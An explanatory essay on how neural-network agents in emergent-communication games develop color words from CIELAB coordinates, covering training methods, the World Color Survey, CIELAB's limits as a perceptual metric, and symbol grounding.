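# Perceptual color spaces such as CIELAB as meanings for communicating agents

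## How do artificial agents develop words for colors?

Emergent communication is the study of signaling systems that computer programs develop by learning to solve a task together. Researchers call the programs agents, and nearly all recent ones are small neural networks, which use adjustable numbers called weights to turn a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. One agent, the speaker, sees something and sends a message, and another, the listener, has to act on the message. In most experiments the agents start with no shared words. If they learn to succeed far more often than they would by chance, the messages must have acquired some kind of meaning, which researchers can then study.

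Color is a common subject for communication games between artificial agents. Experimenters give the agents a fixed set of color samples, or chips, each represented by its three coordinates in CIELAB, a color space whose distances roughly match the differences people see. Some chips are therefore closer together than others, which would not be the case if each chip were represented by an arbitrary label. It is still unclear how much of the vocabulary the agents develop comes from this layout and how much comes from other pressures.

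### One round of the game

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, used 330 color chips and a vocabulary of 1,024 words, which are numbered slots with no initial meaning. In each round, the program draws a target chip at random and feeds its coordinates to the speaker. The speaker's network assigns a probability to each word, and the program draws one word according to those probabilities. The listener receives this word and two chips, the target and a distractor, in random order. It assigns a probability to each chip, and the speaker and listener win if the target gets the higher probability.

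After each round, the training procedure computes a score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the listener gave to the target. The score is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, about 0.7 if it was 0.5 (a coin toss), and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The procedure then adjusts the weights of both networks slightly so that similar rounds will tend to score lower. The pairs needed about six million rounds on average before they stopped improving. Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed only pairs that won at least 95% of their games, so their findings apply to agents that learned to communicate.

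No rule requires the agents to group colors. The speaker has 1,024 words for 330 chips, enough to give each chip its own name, so it would be a finding if the speaker used only a few words.

In a discrimination game, the listener picks the target from a few candidates. In a reconstruction game, the listener gets only the word. Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) used a reconstruction game in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*. Their listener assigned a probability to every color chip in the set and picked one. The reward was exp(−0.001 × d²), where d is the CIELAB distance between the chosen chip and the target. This gives a reward of 1 for an exact match, 0.90 for a miss by 10 units, 0.41 for a miss by 30, and 0.08 for a miss by 50. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) reused this game in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains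 Efficient Color Naming Systems*. They point out that a very large constant in place of 0.001 would reward only exact matches, while a constant of zero would give every guess the full reward.

The choice of game affects how to interpret the results. In the discrimination game, a wrong pick is a loss however similar the two chips were. CIELAB distance matters only through the agents' inputs and the experimenters' rule for how far apart the target and distractor must be. In the reconstruction game, the reward itself depends on distance, so it is less surprising when agents group neighboring chips under one word, because they are partly doing what the reward encourages. Kågebäck and colleagues suggest this effect of the reward as a possible reason why their agents' color maps resembled a purely mathematical clustering of the CIELAB points.

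### Getting a learning signal through a word

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. This number is the gradient, and training moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation finds the gradient by working backwards from the error, which requires every step of the calculation to respond smoothly to small changes.

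The listener can learn by following the slope of the error as its weights change. This doesn't work for the speaker, because its weights affect the error only through a randomly drawn word. Suppose a small adjustment raises the probability of word 17 from 0.40 to 0.41. The speaker will nearly always draw the same word as before, leaving the error unchanged. Occasionally it will draw a different word, and the error will jump. The error therefore has no slope that would show how to adjust the speaker's weights so that it chooses better words.

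Researchers usually get around this in one of two ways. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, does without the slope and uses the outcome of the round. In its common form the speaker's error for a round is

−(r − b) × log p(w | c)

where p(w | c) is the probability that the speaker gave to the word it sent, w, for the chip it saw, c. The reward is r, and b is a baseline, usually the running average of past rewards. Lowering this error makes the word more probable for that chip if the round paid better than average, and less probable if it paid worse. With an average of 0.6, a round that pays 0.9 pushes the word up with strength 0.3, and a round that pays 0.4 pushes it down with strength 0.2. Without the baseline, every word that earned anything would get a push upward, and the useful signal would sit in the small differences between pushes.

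With REINFORCE, the speaker sends a real word throughout training, but learning is slow because each round gives feedback on only the word sent. Kågebäck and colleagues add that each agent is adapting to a partner that is also changing.

The other remedy, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the draw with a smooth imitation of it. The speaker's message during training is a list of numbers, one per word:

y = softmax((log p + g) / τ)

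Here p is the speaker's list of word probabilities, g is a list of random numbers drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Picking the word with the largest value of log p + g would be the same as drawing a word at random according to p. Softmax instead gives that word the largest share and the other words smaller ones. Because the randomness comes from outside the network, the gradient can pass through to the speaker's weights.

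The temperature, τ, sets how closely the blend of words imitates a single word. Without the random numbers, three words with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have exactly those shares of the blend at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the first word gets more than 99.9%, so the blend is almost a single word. At 10, the shares are about 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the listener can read fine gradations in the blend that no single word could carry, but after training the speaker has to send one real word.

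Kågebäck and colleagues mostly used a cruder method for the same purpose. Their speaker sent all its word probabilities with random noise added, and the noise gradually drove it to put nearly all the weight on one word. They also trained some pairs on strictly discrete messages. This took longer, but the resulting divisions of the chips were nearly as similar to those of the noisy-message pairs as two runs of the same method were to each other. The shortcut seems harmless in that game but not everywhere, since Chaabouni and colleagues found that smoother messages in training led to different vocabularies.

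### Naming systems and the World Color Survey

After training, researchers record the words the speaker uses for each color chip. Chaabouni and colleagues drew 25 words per chip from the speaker's probabilities and recorded how often each word came up. If word 17 came up fifteen times and word 402 ten times, their frequencies for that chip were 0.6 and 0.4. The frequencies for all the chips make up a naming system. Kågebäck and colleagues recorded only the most probable word for each chip, which divides the chips into regions.

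Linguists had already interviewed people in much the same way. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared the color words of 20 languages and concluded that all of them draw on eleven universal categories, which enter a language in a partly fixed order. Anthropologists objected at once. Kay and Cook (2015) recount in *World Color Survey* that Berlin and Kay had sometimes questioned only one speaker per language, that all the speakers also knew English, and that the interviews took place around San Francisco.

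The World Color Survey began in 1976 in response to these complaints. Linguist-missionaries collected color names from speakers of 110 unwritten languages, averaging 24 speakers per language, in the places where people spoke them. They showed each speaker 330 color chips one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and asked for a short name for each. Then they laid out the full palette and asked for the best example of each basic color word.

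The 330 chips consist of a grid of 40 hues by 8 levels of lightness, each at the strongest saturation available, and ten neutral chips from black through gray to white. Most of the chips therefore lie on the outer surface of the range of colors, and the dull and pale shades inside it are largely missing from the grid and from simulations that use it.

Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, used the survey to test whether languages name colors in similar ways. They converted the chips to CIELAB, because the Munsell system that defines the chips has no psychologically meaningful measure of distance. They reduced each color word to a central point and measured how tightly the points of different languages cluster. They then built 1,000 artificial surveys by rotating each language's words around the hue circle by a random angle. The real words clustered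 more tightly than those in any artificial survey. The languages still differ a good deal, and most of the 110 use a single word for green and blue. To fit these data well, a simulation has to produce vocabularies that vary but still resemble each other.

### From language games to neural networks

Color became the standard test case partly because the survey gives modelers 110 human naming systems for the same chips that the agents see. The other reason is that color varies continuously. As Kågebäck and colleagues note, an experimenter can turn red into orange in small steps but cannot turn a car into a truck the same way. Speakers therefore choose where to switch from one color word to another, and experimenters can measure where they do.

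The psychologist Stevan Harnad argued early on, in *Language and the game of life* (2005), that color categories are unrepresentative of categories in general, and that language is more than naming things both parties can already see. This objection seems right about how far the results generalize, but it matters less for the narrower question of how perception and communication together divide up a continuous range.

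Harnad was replying to Steels and Belpaeme (2005), whose *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language* set the pattern for the field. They wanted to know how robots might come to share categories that nobody had programmed into them. Each of their agents represented a color category as a small set of units. Each unit responded most strongly to one point in CIELAB and more weakly to points farther away, and a color chip belonged to whichever category responded most. A separate memory linked categories to words, and each link had a strength between 0 and 1. Unlike modern neural networks, these agents were not trained end to end.

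In Steels and Belpaeme's discrimination game, a single agent sees four chips and must find a category that fits one of them, the topic, and none of the others. If it fails, it either makes a new category centered on the topic or extends an old one. In their guessing game, which has two players, the speaker finds a category that singles out the topic and sends the word it links most strongly to that category, or invents a string of syllables if it has no word. The hearer points to the chip that best fits the category it has linked to that word. After a success, both agents strengthen the link they used by 0.1 and weaken competing links by the same amount. After a failure, they weaken the link they used, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer adjusts its categories.

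Agents that only played alone learned to tell the chips apart almost every time, but each divided the colors in its own way. When populations of ten agents also played the guessing game, they reached about 90% communicative success and their categories converged. On Steels and Belpaeme's measure of mismatch, two agents from the same population differed by more than 9 without language and by 0.3 to 0.55 with it. Agents from separate populations still differed by roughly 4 to 6 with language.

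The populations all had the same perception, learning rules and set of 1,269 chips, so the geometry of CIELAB did not determine the categories in this model. The categories may have differed partly because of the design, since a new category is placed wherever an agent happened to fail, and the effects of these chance placements can last. Steels and Belpaeme also had agents learn alone from the colors in photographs of nature and of cities, which are very unevenly distributed. These agents' categories were more alike, but still not the same.

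Later models still used populations of agents but changed the rules. In *Domain learning naming game for color categorization*, Li, Fan and Tang (2017) had 300 agents name points throughout CIELAB. They set two thresholds by hand, one for when colors count as indistinguishable and one for when they count as plainly different. The population ended with four color names, but raising the second threshold from 20 to 30 cut the average number of names to 1.6. Because the result depends so much on a setting the modelers chose, it is hard to say what the simulation explains.

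Neural networks became the usual agents in this research around 2020. Much of their appeal is that engineers had developed them for other purposes, without any theory of color naming in mind. Chaabouni and colleagues compare them to animal models in biology. Their networks and those of Kågebäck and colleagues were rewarded only for playing the communication game well, and they developed vocabularies that balance detail and simplicity about as well as human ones do.

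These agents, like those of Steels and Belpaeme, started with no color words, but since 2025 some agents have started with English ones. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025), in *NeLLCom-Lex*, first trained a speaker and a listener on about 12,400 rounds of a game in which people had successfully used a single word to pick out one of three colors. The two agents then played with each other, learning by REINFORCE, and could change how they used the words. They kept much of the human pattern, including using a more specific word when the three colors are close. But their categories also took on shapes that human color words rarely have. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, tried to correct this by giving one speaker as many as 30 listeners.

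## What is CIELAB, and how well do its distances match what people see?

The results of these simulations depend partly on how well CIELAB distances match the differences people see. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE), which sets standards for measuring light and color, recommended CIELAB in 1976 along with a second space, CIELUV, because laboratories and manufacturers were using many incompatible formulas for color difference. CIE wanted a uniform color space, which Luo defines in the *Encyclopedia of Color Science and Technology* as one where equal distances should represent equal perceived differences. The current standard, ISO/CIE's *Colorimetry* (2019), describes CIELAB as only "approximately uniform".

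### From light to three coordinates

Light is a mixture of wavelengths, and describing it fully requires the amount of each one. The eye records much less because daylight color vision relies on three kinds of cone cell, each sensitive to a different range of wavelengths. Two physically different lights look the same if they excite all three kinds equally.

CIE expresses the same information as three values called X, Y and Z. Each is a weighted sum over the wavelengths, and the weights come from experiments in which people adjusted a mixture of three lamps until it matched a test light. The three values are combinations of the cone responses, and Y also measures luminance, the physical counterpart of brightness. Lights with equal X, Y and Z look alike to the average observer. But the matches don't measure how different two lights look when they don't match, as the vision scientist David Brainard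 points out in a commentary on color geometry (Brainard (2022), *Proximity matters*).

CIELAB tries to supply that missing information in two steps. It divides X, Y and Z by the values of a reference white (Xn, Yn and Zn), normally a perfectly white surface under the same lamp. This is a crude stand-in for the eye's own adjustment to the lighting, which keeps paper looking white both in daylight and under a yellowish bulb. It then takes the cube root of each ratio, because perceived lightness grows more slowly than the amount of light. A surface that reflects 18% of the light gets a lightness of about 50, halfway between black and white. If x, y and z stand for the cube roots of the three ratios, the coordinates are:

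L* = 116y − 16

a* = 500(x − y)

b* = 200(y − z)

For very dark colors, where a ratio t is (6/29)³ (about 0.009) or less, the straight line (841/108)t + 4/29 replaces the cube root, which becomes infinitely steep at zero.

L* runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Reddish colors have a positive a* and greenish ones a negative a*, while b* is positive for yellowish colors and negative for bluish ones. In a gray all three ratios are equal, so a* and b* are both zero. A color's distance from the gray axis is its chroma, which is roughly how vivid it is, and its direction from that axis is its hue. The distance between two colors is the ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance:

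d = √[(ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²]

### Converting a red and an orange

Screens usually code colors in sRGB, with a number from 0 to 255 for each of the red, green and blue elements. Take the pure red (255, 0, 0) and the orange (255, 165, 0). The codes are not proportional to light, so each one needs decoding: divide it by 255, add 0.055, divide by 1.055 and raise the result to the power 2.4. (Very small codes follow a simpler rule, and zero stays zero.) The orange's green code of 165 comes out at 0.376, so that element gives off 38% of its full light. The sRGB standard then fixes how much each element contributes to X, Y and Z:

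X = 0.4124 R + 0.3576 G + 0.1805 B

Y = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

Z = 0.0193 R + 0.1192 G + 0.9505 B

The reference white is D65, a standard daylight, with X, Y and Z of 0.9505, 1 and 1.0888.

| Step | Red | Orange |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded R, G, B | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.376, 0 |
| X, Y, Z | 0.412, 0.213, 0.019 | 0.547, 0.482, 0.064 |
| After division by white | 0.434, 0.213, 0.018 | 0.575, 0.482, 0.059 |
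| After the cube root | 0.757, 0.597, 0.261 | 0.832, 0.784, 0.389 |
| L*, a*, b* | 53.2, 80.1, 67.2 | 74.9, 23.9, 79.0 |

The orange is lighter by 21.7, less red by 56.2 and more yellow by 11.8. The distance is the square root of 21.7² + 56.2² + 11.8², or about 61.

### From distance to similarity

Research on color naming usually turns this distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, with the formula that Kågebäck and colleagues used as their reward:

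similarity = exp(−0.001 × d²)

They took the constant from a 2007 study of color naming by Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal.

| Distance | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 61 (red and orange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The function is a bell curve that falls fastest at about 22 units, passes one half at about 26, and is nearly flat beyond 60. Kågebäck and colleagues justify the flat end by arguing that past some point, two colors look so different that people don't notice any further distance. An agent that mistakes red for orange therefore earns almost as little as one that mistakes red for blue.

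### Where CIELAB enters a simulation

To say that a simulation "uses CIELAB" can mean several things, and a single study often combines them:

- Input: the speaker's network receives L*, a* and b* as its view of the color.
- Reward: the agents earn more when the listener's guess lies close to the target.
- Distractors: the experimenter sets a minimum distance between the target and the wrong answer. Chaabouni and colleagues ranked the distances between all pairs of chips and set the minimum at a chosen percentile of that ranking, from the 20th to the 80th.
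- Noise or uncertainty: Kågebäck and colleagues added random shifts to the coordinates before the speaker saw them, with a standard deviation of 1 to about 23 units. Other models treat the speaker's meaning as a blur over neighboring chips.
- Measures: after training, researchers use distances to score the vocabulary. One such score rewards a naming system for putting chips with a similarity above one half (closer than about 26 units) under the same word, and for separating the rest.

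In Chaabouni and colleagues' study, the blur around each meaning has a standard deviation of 8 units. They use it only to compute their measures, so it can't have influenced what the agents learned.

When CIELAB supplies only the input, its distances constrain the agents very little. The first layer of Kågebäck and colleagues' speaker has 20 units, each of which computes a weighted sum of L*, a* and b* using its own learned weights. Training can set a unit's weight on L* to zero, so that it responds identically to a light gray and a dark gray, or make its weight on b* ten times larger. Later layers can distort the space further. The conversion from X, Y and Z to CIELAB is also reversible, so a network given X, Y and Z would receive the same information and could in principle learn the conversion itself.

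The choice of input still affects which solutions are easy to learn. A network's output tends to change gradually with its input, so neighboring chips tend to share a word until training teaches the network to distinguish them. The coordinates with the largest spread also have the most influence at the start of training. Among the survey's chips, the standard deviation is 23.3 for lightness and 29.0 and 32.9 for the other two coordinates.

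Noise is harder for the network to undo. If the experimenter adds it to the coordinates before they reach the network, a weight that stretches an axis stretches the noise on that axis by the same factor, so the network still can't reliably tell the same chips apart. A reward based on distance also constrains the agents, because they learn to satisfy it whether or not the distances are right. Errors in CIELAB therefore matter most when the experimenter builds its distances into the noise or the reward.

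### The average observer and the reference white

CIELAB describes how an average person with normal color vision sees a patch of color under controlled conditions. ISO/CIE recommend one set of wavelength weights for patches that fill between 1 and 4 degrees of the visual field, and another for larger ones. They exclude colors that look like light sources. Bouman warns in his lecture notes, *Digital Image Processing* (2025), that the space works well for paint but poorly when applied directly to detailed images. Color chips are plain patches, so they fall well within CIELAB's intended use.

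The reference white also affects the coordinates. *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (Stark, Turton and Bujack, 2025) lists the sRGB blue #3DB8F3 at (70, −20, −40). These values fit D50, a white common in printing that is yellower than D65. Under D65, the same code converts to about (70.7, −14.5, −38.9), almost 6 units away. ISO/CIE therefore require the same white for all colors being compared. A few units make little difference to categories as wide as "blue", as long as every chip is converted the same way.

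### Uneven distances

People notice a one-unit change more easily in some parts of CIELAB than in others, and more easily among near-grays than among vivid colors. CIE's later formula, CIEDE2000, keeps the CIELAB coordinates but splits the difference between two colors into lightness, chroma and hue, and divides each part by a weight that depends on where the colors lie. It also includes a correction for blues. Li and colleagues used it in their naming game because they considered plain Euclidean distance a poor match for human perception. They repeat a rule of thumb that people can't see a difference of 1 or less and notice a difference of 2 to 10 at a glance.

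For the red and orange above, CIEDE2000 divides the lightness difference by 1.2, the hue difference by 1.9 and the chroma difference by 5.2. The distance falls from 61 to about 34, which raises the reward for confusing the two colors from 0.02 to 0.32 under the similarity function. The smaller distance isn't necessarily the right one, since CIEDE2000 was meant for small differences. But the choice of formula can change the reward a lot.

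CIEDE2000 has two drawbacks for simulations. First, it is only a formula for color differences and has no color space of its own, as Seymour (2015) notes in *Working Toward a Color Space Built on DE2000*. An experimenter can use it to compute the reward or choose distractors, but it gives no coordinates to feed to a network. Second, it does not always behave as a true distance, as *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* (2019) illustrates.

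### Large differences are less than the sum of small ones

CIELAB's designers mainly wanted to predict how people see small color differences, such as a slight mismatch between two batches of paint. Studies of color cognition use it for much larger differences, and Brainard cites the 2007 study by Regier and colleagues as an example. He considers this use reasonable given what color scientists know, but warns that "this generalization is not secure".

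CIELAB treats a large color difference as the sum of the small differences along the way. Color scientists have long known that its flat geometry is too simple. The traditional remedy is a Riemannian space, in which the measure of distance can vary from place to place and the distance between two colors is the length of the shortest path between them. Distances in a Riemannian space also add up this way, so if B lies on the shortest path from A to C, the distance from A to C must equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

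In 2022 Roxana Bujack and colleagues tested this prediction by asking participants which of two grays was more similar to a reference gray. The experiment used 320 such triads and collected 250 to 300 answers for each (Teti, Turton and colleagues, 2022, *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*). Bujack's team then fitted two models, one in which small differences add up to the large difference they span, and one in which the large difference is less than their sum. The second model predicted held-out answers substantially better. Because of this effect, known as diminishing returns, no Riemannian space can fit both small and large differences, however carefully its local distances are adjusted.

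Brainard found the test compelling but raised two concerns. The team had assumed, without checking, that the shortest path between two grays runs through other grays. They had also collected the answers online and pooled them, and a pattern in pooled answers may not hold for each person. Stark and colleagues have since addressed part of this. They cite an in-person version of the gray experiment that gave consistent results, and they ran a new online study with 755 participants on two lines through colors of equal lightness, from green to pink and from blue to orange. Diminishing returns appeared on both lines, but the strength differed, since a correction fitted to one line predicted answers on the other less well. They pooled these answers too, so it's still unclear whether the pattern holds for each person.

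Treating lightness separately from a* and b* can make distances match judgments of large color differences better. In *Distance metrics for very large color differences*, Abasi, Amani Tehran and Fairchild (2019) showed 17 observers two pairs of colors at a time and asked which pair differed more. The colors in a pair were 13 to 87 CIELAB units apart. CIELAB distance explained 23% of the variation in the judgments and CIEDE2000 explained 60%. HyAB, a simple formula that adds the lightness difference to the Euclidean distance in a* and b*, explained 78%.

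One of their examples shows why. Two colors of equal lightness are 39.3 units apart. Making one of them 11 units lighter raises the CIELAB distance only to 40.8, because the formula squares each difference, so the larger ones dominate. The HyAB distance rises from 39.3 to 50.3, which is closer to what observers reported. The 23% figure probably makes CIELAB look worse than it would on an ordinary selection of colors, though, because in 90 of the 125 comparisons the experimenters chose pairs that CIELAB rated as nearly equal.

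Color scientists haven't settled on a replacement for CIELAB. *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* (2026) states that color space still lacks a generally accepted perceptual metric. There has been more progress on differences that people can barely see. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (2026) reports measurements that fit a locally Euclidean geometry, but that geometry doesn't extend to large differences.

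### Which errors matter for color words

Diminishing returns should matter little in a discrimination game that excludes only the nearest distractors. If perceived difference were simply a compressed version of CIELAB distance, the ranking of the distances would stay the same. Chaabouni and colleagues chose distractors by percentile, so the same chips would remain eligible. Compression is stronger in some directions than in others, so some pairs would change order in the ranking, but this should have little effect on such a game.

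A reconstruction game is more exposed to errors in CIELAB distances. According to Abasi and colleagues, most color-difference formulas were fitted to differences under about 5 units. Over that range the similarity function falls only from 1 to 0.98. Nearly all the variation in reward comes from distances of 10 to 50 units, where CIELAB is much less reliable. A 10% error in a distance of 30 units puts the similarity anywhere from 0.34 to 0.48. Beyond about 80 units errors hardly matter, because the reward is close to zero.

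The balance between lightness, chroma and hue is probably the biggest concern, because it affects which distinctions are worth naming. Most of the survey's chips lie far from gray, where CIELAB and CIEDE2000 differ most in how they measure chroma. This also affects the uneven outline of the chip set, which depends on how much chroma each hue can reach. *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* describes a related effect called hue superimportance, in which people see such large differences between hues that a full hue circle has a circumference of about 4πr. That is twice the circumference of a circle in a flat space like CIELAB, so CIELAB can't represent the effect.

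Human languages with few color words tend to separate light from dark, but the agents in Kågebäck and colleagues' study did not when they had few words. The researchers suspect that the noise was the cause, because it was equally strong in all three coordinates although lightness varies least among the chips. Abasi and colleagues' findings suggest the Euclidean reward as another possible cause, because it gives too little credit for getting lightness right when the colors also differ in hue. Running the game again with HyAB in the reward would help to tell these explanations apart.

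Fitting a space to people's judgments of large color differences could introduce a different problem. Large differences often cross the boundary between two color categories, and *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) found that the influence of categories grows with the size of the difference. If some of that influence comes from language, a space that matched these judgments perfectly would already reflect human color words, which would make it a poor starting point for testing whether agents develop similar words on their own. CIELAB has an advantage here because it is based on color matching and small differences.

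### Other color spaces

CIELUV has the same lightness coordinate as CIELAB but calculates the other two differently, and has been popular for work with colored lights and displays. CAM16-UCS comes from a color appearance model, which takes the lighting, background and surroundings as additional inputs. OKLab, which the engineer Björn Ottosson published in 2020, has the same general structure as CIELAB, with a cube root between two blending steps, but predicts hue better. In CIELAB, a vivid blue that fades toward gray along a straight line drifts into purple, and OKLab largely avoids this.

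All three provide coordinates, so an experimenter can feed any of them to a network in place of CIELAB, but they are less certain to improve a reward based on large distances. Abasi and colleagues note that the uniform spaces built on CAM16's predecessor, CIECAM02, do not seem to do significantly better than CIELAB on large differences. Brainard suggests nonmetric multidimensional scaling, which places colors in a space using only the order of people's similarity judgments, without assuming that distances add up.

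## Why give agents a color vector instead of a symbolic triplet?

In many simulations of language, agents exchange meanings made of arbitrary labels and use no perceptual space. This works well for some questions. Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2023) built one such simulation, NeLLCom, in *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents*. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues later adapted it into a color-naming framework, NeLLCom-Lex, so comparing the two shows what changing from labels to colors involves.

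### Meanings made of labels

A meaning in NeLLCom is a triplet: an action, the character who performs it and the character who undergoes it. CHASE, TOM, JERRY stands for Tom chasing Jerry. With ten characters, eight actions and no character acting on itself, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 meanings. The speaker's network receives each label as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the label. The network then produces a sequence of words, from which the listener has to rebuild all three labels.

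The agents first learn a miniature language from examples, then continue learning with REINFORCE as they talk to each other. Lian and colleagues compared two languages, one with a fixed subject-object-verb order and one that puts the object first half the time. In both, a marker follows two thirds of the objects. Without a marker, "Tom Jerry chase" is clear in the fixed-order language, but in the flexible one either character could be doing the chasing. Listeners who had only learned from examples therefore recovered 38.7% of new meanings in the flexible language. After about 40 rounds of communication training, they recovered 61.5%.

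Both languages changed. Speakers of the fixed-order language gradually dropped the marker, which they didn't need. Speakers of the flexible language came to put the object first about twice as often as the subject, and kept the marker about 55% of the time. In a 2017 experiment by Maryia Fedzechkina and colleagues, learners of a similar fixed-order language also dropped the marker, but most learners of the flexible language kept both orders and used the marker more consistently.

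Labels suit this kind of question because it is about how words combine. Each label corresponds to exactly one word, which gives a vocabulary of 10 + 8 + 1 = 19 words, and the question of how much the word for Tom covers never arises. Lian and colleagues deliberately left out vision because they were not studying how images are turned into meanings. In *NeLLCom-X*, Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024) kept the labels, using the same 720 meanings with agents who both speak and listen, and found that larger groups developed less redundant languages. Lian (2025) also used the labels in a doctoral thesis, *Emergence of linguistic universals in neural agents via artificial language learning*.

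Zhang and colleagues wanted to study how the meanings of words change, which requires meanings that can broaden and narrow. Their agents communicated about CIELAB coordinates instead of triplets, chose among three colors instead of rebuilding a triplet, and used single words instead of sequences. They kept the two stages of training.

### Shuffling the chips

If an experimenter gave the 330 color chips one-hot codes instead of coordinates, every pair of chips would be √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 apart, because any two codes differ in exactly two places. A pink would be as far from a slightly lighter pink as from black.

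If we shuffle the codes so that each chip gets the code of another chip at random, any strategy wins as often as before, because every pair of codes still comes up equally often when the program draws targets and distractors uniformly. Training doesn't favor one arrangement over another either, because the networks start with random weights that follow the same distribution for every position in the code. So the agents are no more likely to put 33 reds under one word than 33 chips chosen at random.

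The number of chips per word matters because the listener can only guess when the target and the distractor share a word. If ten words cover 33 chips each, the distractor shares the target's word in 32 of 329 cases, or 9.7%, and the agents lose half of those rounds. Their success rate is therefore 95.1%, regardless of which chips share a word. It would be lower if some words covered more chips than others.

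Triplets have a little more structure. Two triplets are 1.41 apart if they differ in one label, 2 if they differ in two and 2.45 if they differ in all three. "Tom chases Jerry" is closer to "Tom chases Spike" than to "Spike hugs Butch", and these shared labels let a network learn that part of an utterance stands for part of a meaning. But the labels within a slot have no order. Tom is no more like Jerry than like any other character, and an experimenter could shuffle the ten characters without affecting the game.

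Coordinates alone don't change which vocabularies win the most games. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a discrimination game with independently drawn candidates, agents can play optimally even if the inputs that share a message have nothing in common. In a reconstruction game that penalizes the squared distance between the guess and the target, every optimal vocabulary groups similar inputs.

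Four grays with lightness 10, 20, 80 and 90 are enough to show the difference between the discrimination game and the reconstruction game. The speaker has two words and uses each for two grays. In the discrimination game, the distractor is one of the other three grays. In the reconstruction game, the listener estimates the lightness, and its best estimate is the average of the two grays that share the word.

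| Grays that share a word | Success rate, discrimination | Average squared error, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20; 80 and 90 | 83% | 25 |
| 10 and 80; 20 and 90 | 83% | 1,225 |
| 10 and 90; 20 and 80 | 83% | 1,250 |

The proof assumes a listener that can learn any strategy, but real networks are more limited. A minimum distance between target and distractor, like the one Chaabouni and colleagues set, also favors sensible groupings, because chips closer than that never appear in the same round and one word can cover them without reducing accuracy.

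### What coordinates add

If the game alone doesn't favor sensible groupings, the groupings depend largely on how the networks learn. A speaker with one-hot inputs has separate first-layer weights for each chip, so training on one red doesn't change those weights for the red next to it. A speaker with coordinates uses the same weights for every chip, so neighboring chips tend to share a word early in training. It can also name a color that wasn't in its training data, whereas a one-hot code for 330 chips has no position for a new one.

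Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) found in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* that untrained speakers gave somewhat similar messages to similar objects, even though their listeners could not interpret them. Some of the structure in an emergent vocabulary may therefore come from the network rather than from communication.

Coordinates also make it possible to define several things that linguists want to know about a word:

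- A prototype, or most typical member, is the average position of the colors that share a word. With one-hot codes, the average of 33 chips is exactly as far from each of the 33, so no chip is a better example than another.
- A fuzzy border is a stretch of color space over which the speaker gradually switches words. Suppose the probability of "red" falls smoothly from 98% at the pure red of the earlier example to 2% at the orange 61 units away. It might then pass 88% a quarter of the way along, 50% at the midpoint and 12% at three quarters. One-hot codes have no midpoint.
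- Broadening and narrowing are changes in the spread of a word, which Zhang and colleagues measure as the average CIELAB distance between the colors it names. If "red" starts to cover oranges, its spread grows. With one-hot codes the spread of every word that covers at least two chips would be 1.41, however many it covered.

### Does a color vector ground a word?

An older argument for perceptual inputs concerns meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains meaningless marks with more meaningless marks, so the learner never gets to anything the marks stand for. NeLLCom's agents are in much the same position. The listener turns words back into labels such as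 CHASE, and only the experimenter knows that CHASE has to do with running after someone.

Harnad proposed to build symbols up from the senses. The lowest level consists of icons, internal copies of what reaches the eye or ear. Icons are enough for telling two things apart and judging how alike they are, but not for naming them, because icons blend into each other without natural breaks. Naming requires a second kind of representation, which keeps only the features that separate members of a category from everything else. He suggested that neural networks could learn these features from feedback. The names of these categories could then be combined into descriptions, so someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" could recognize a zebra at first sight.

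The color game follows the lower part of this scheme closely. The coordinates blend continuously, as icons do, the speaker's network reduces them to categories, and the word names the category. The upper part is missing because single color words don't combine. Harnad called a set of names that can't be combined "just an inert taxonomy". Symbolic triplets do combine, but they have no link to perception.

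CIELAB coordinates also probably do not count as icons. They are three numbers in a system people designed, and the agents read them from a file rather than sensing light. "Picking" a chip only means assigning it a high probability. Even a true icon would not be enough for Harnad, who wrote that an icon no more means its object than the image in a camera does.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes this objection more precise by separating several things that researchers call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to a sensory representation, while referential grounding links it to the thing in the world. Linking a word to a list of sensory numbers only connects two representations, so it leaves open what the numbers are about. On the theories of meaning the paper draws on, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing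 and if evolution or learning has given it the function of doing so. A state with such a function can be wrong, which is part of representing something.

The color agents seem to meet some of this standard. Training gives each word a function, and a speaker that sends its usual word for greens when the target is red has made a mistake. The words are linked to real colors indirectly, through the people who measured the chips and the volunteers whose color matches underlie CIELAB. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models trained only on text can have referential grounding through the people who wrote it, without senses or a body. On their view, the color agents could have it too, even though they don't see or act.

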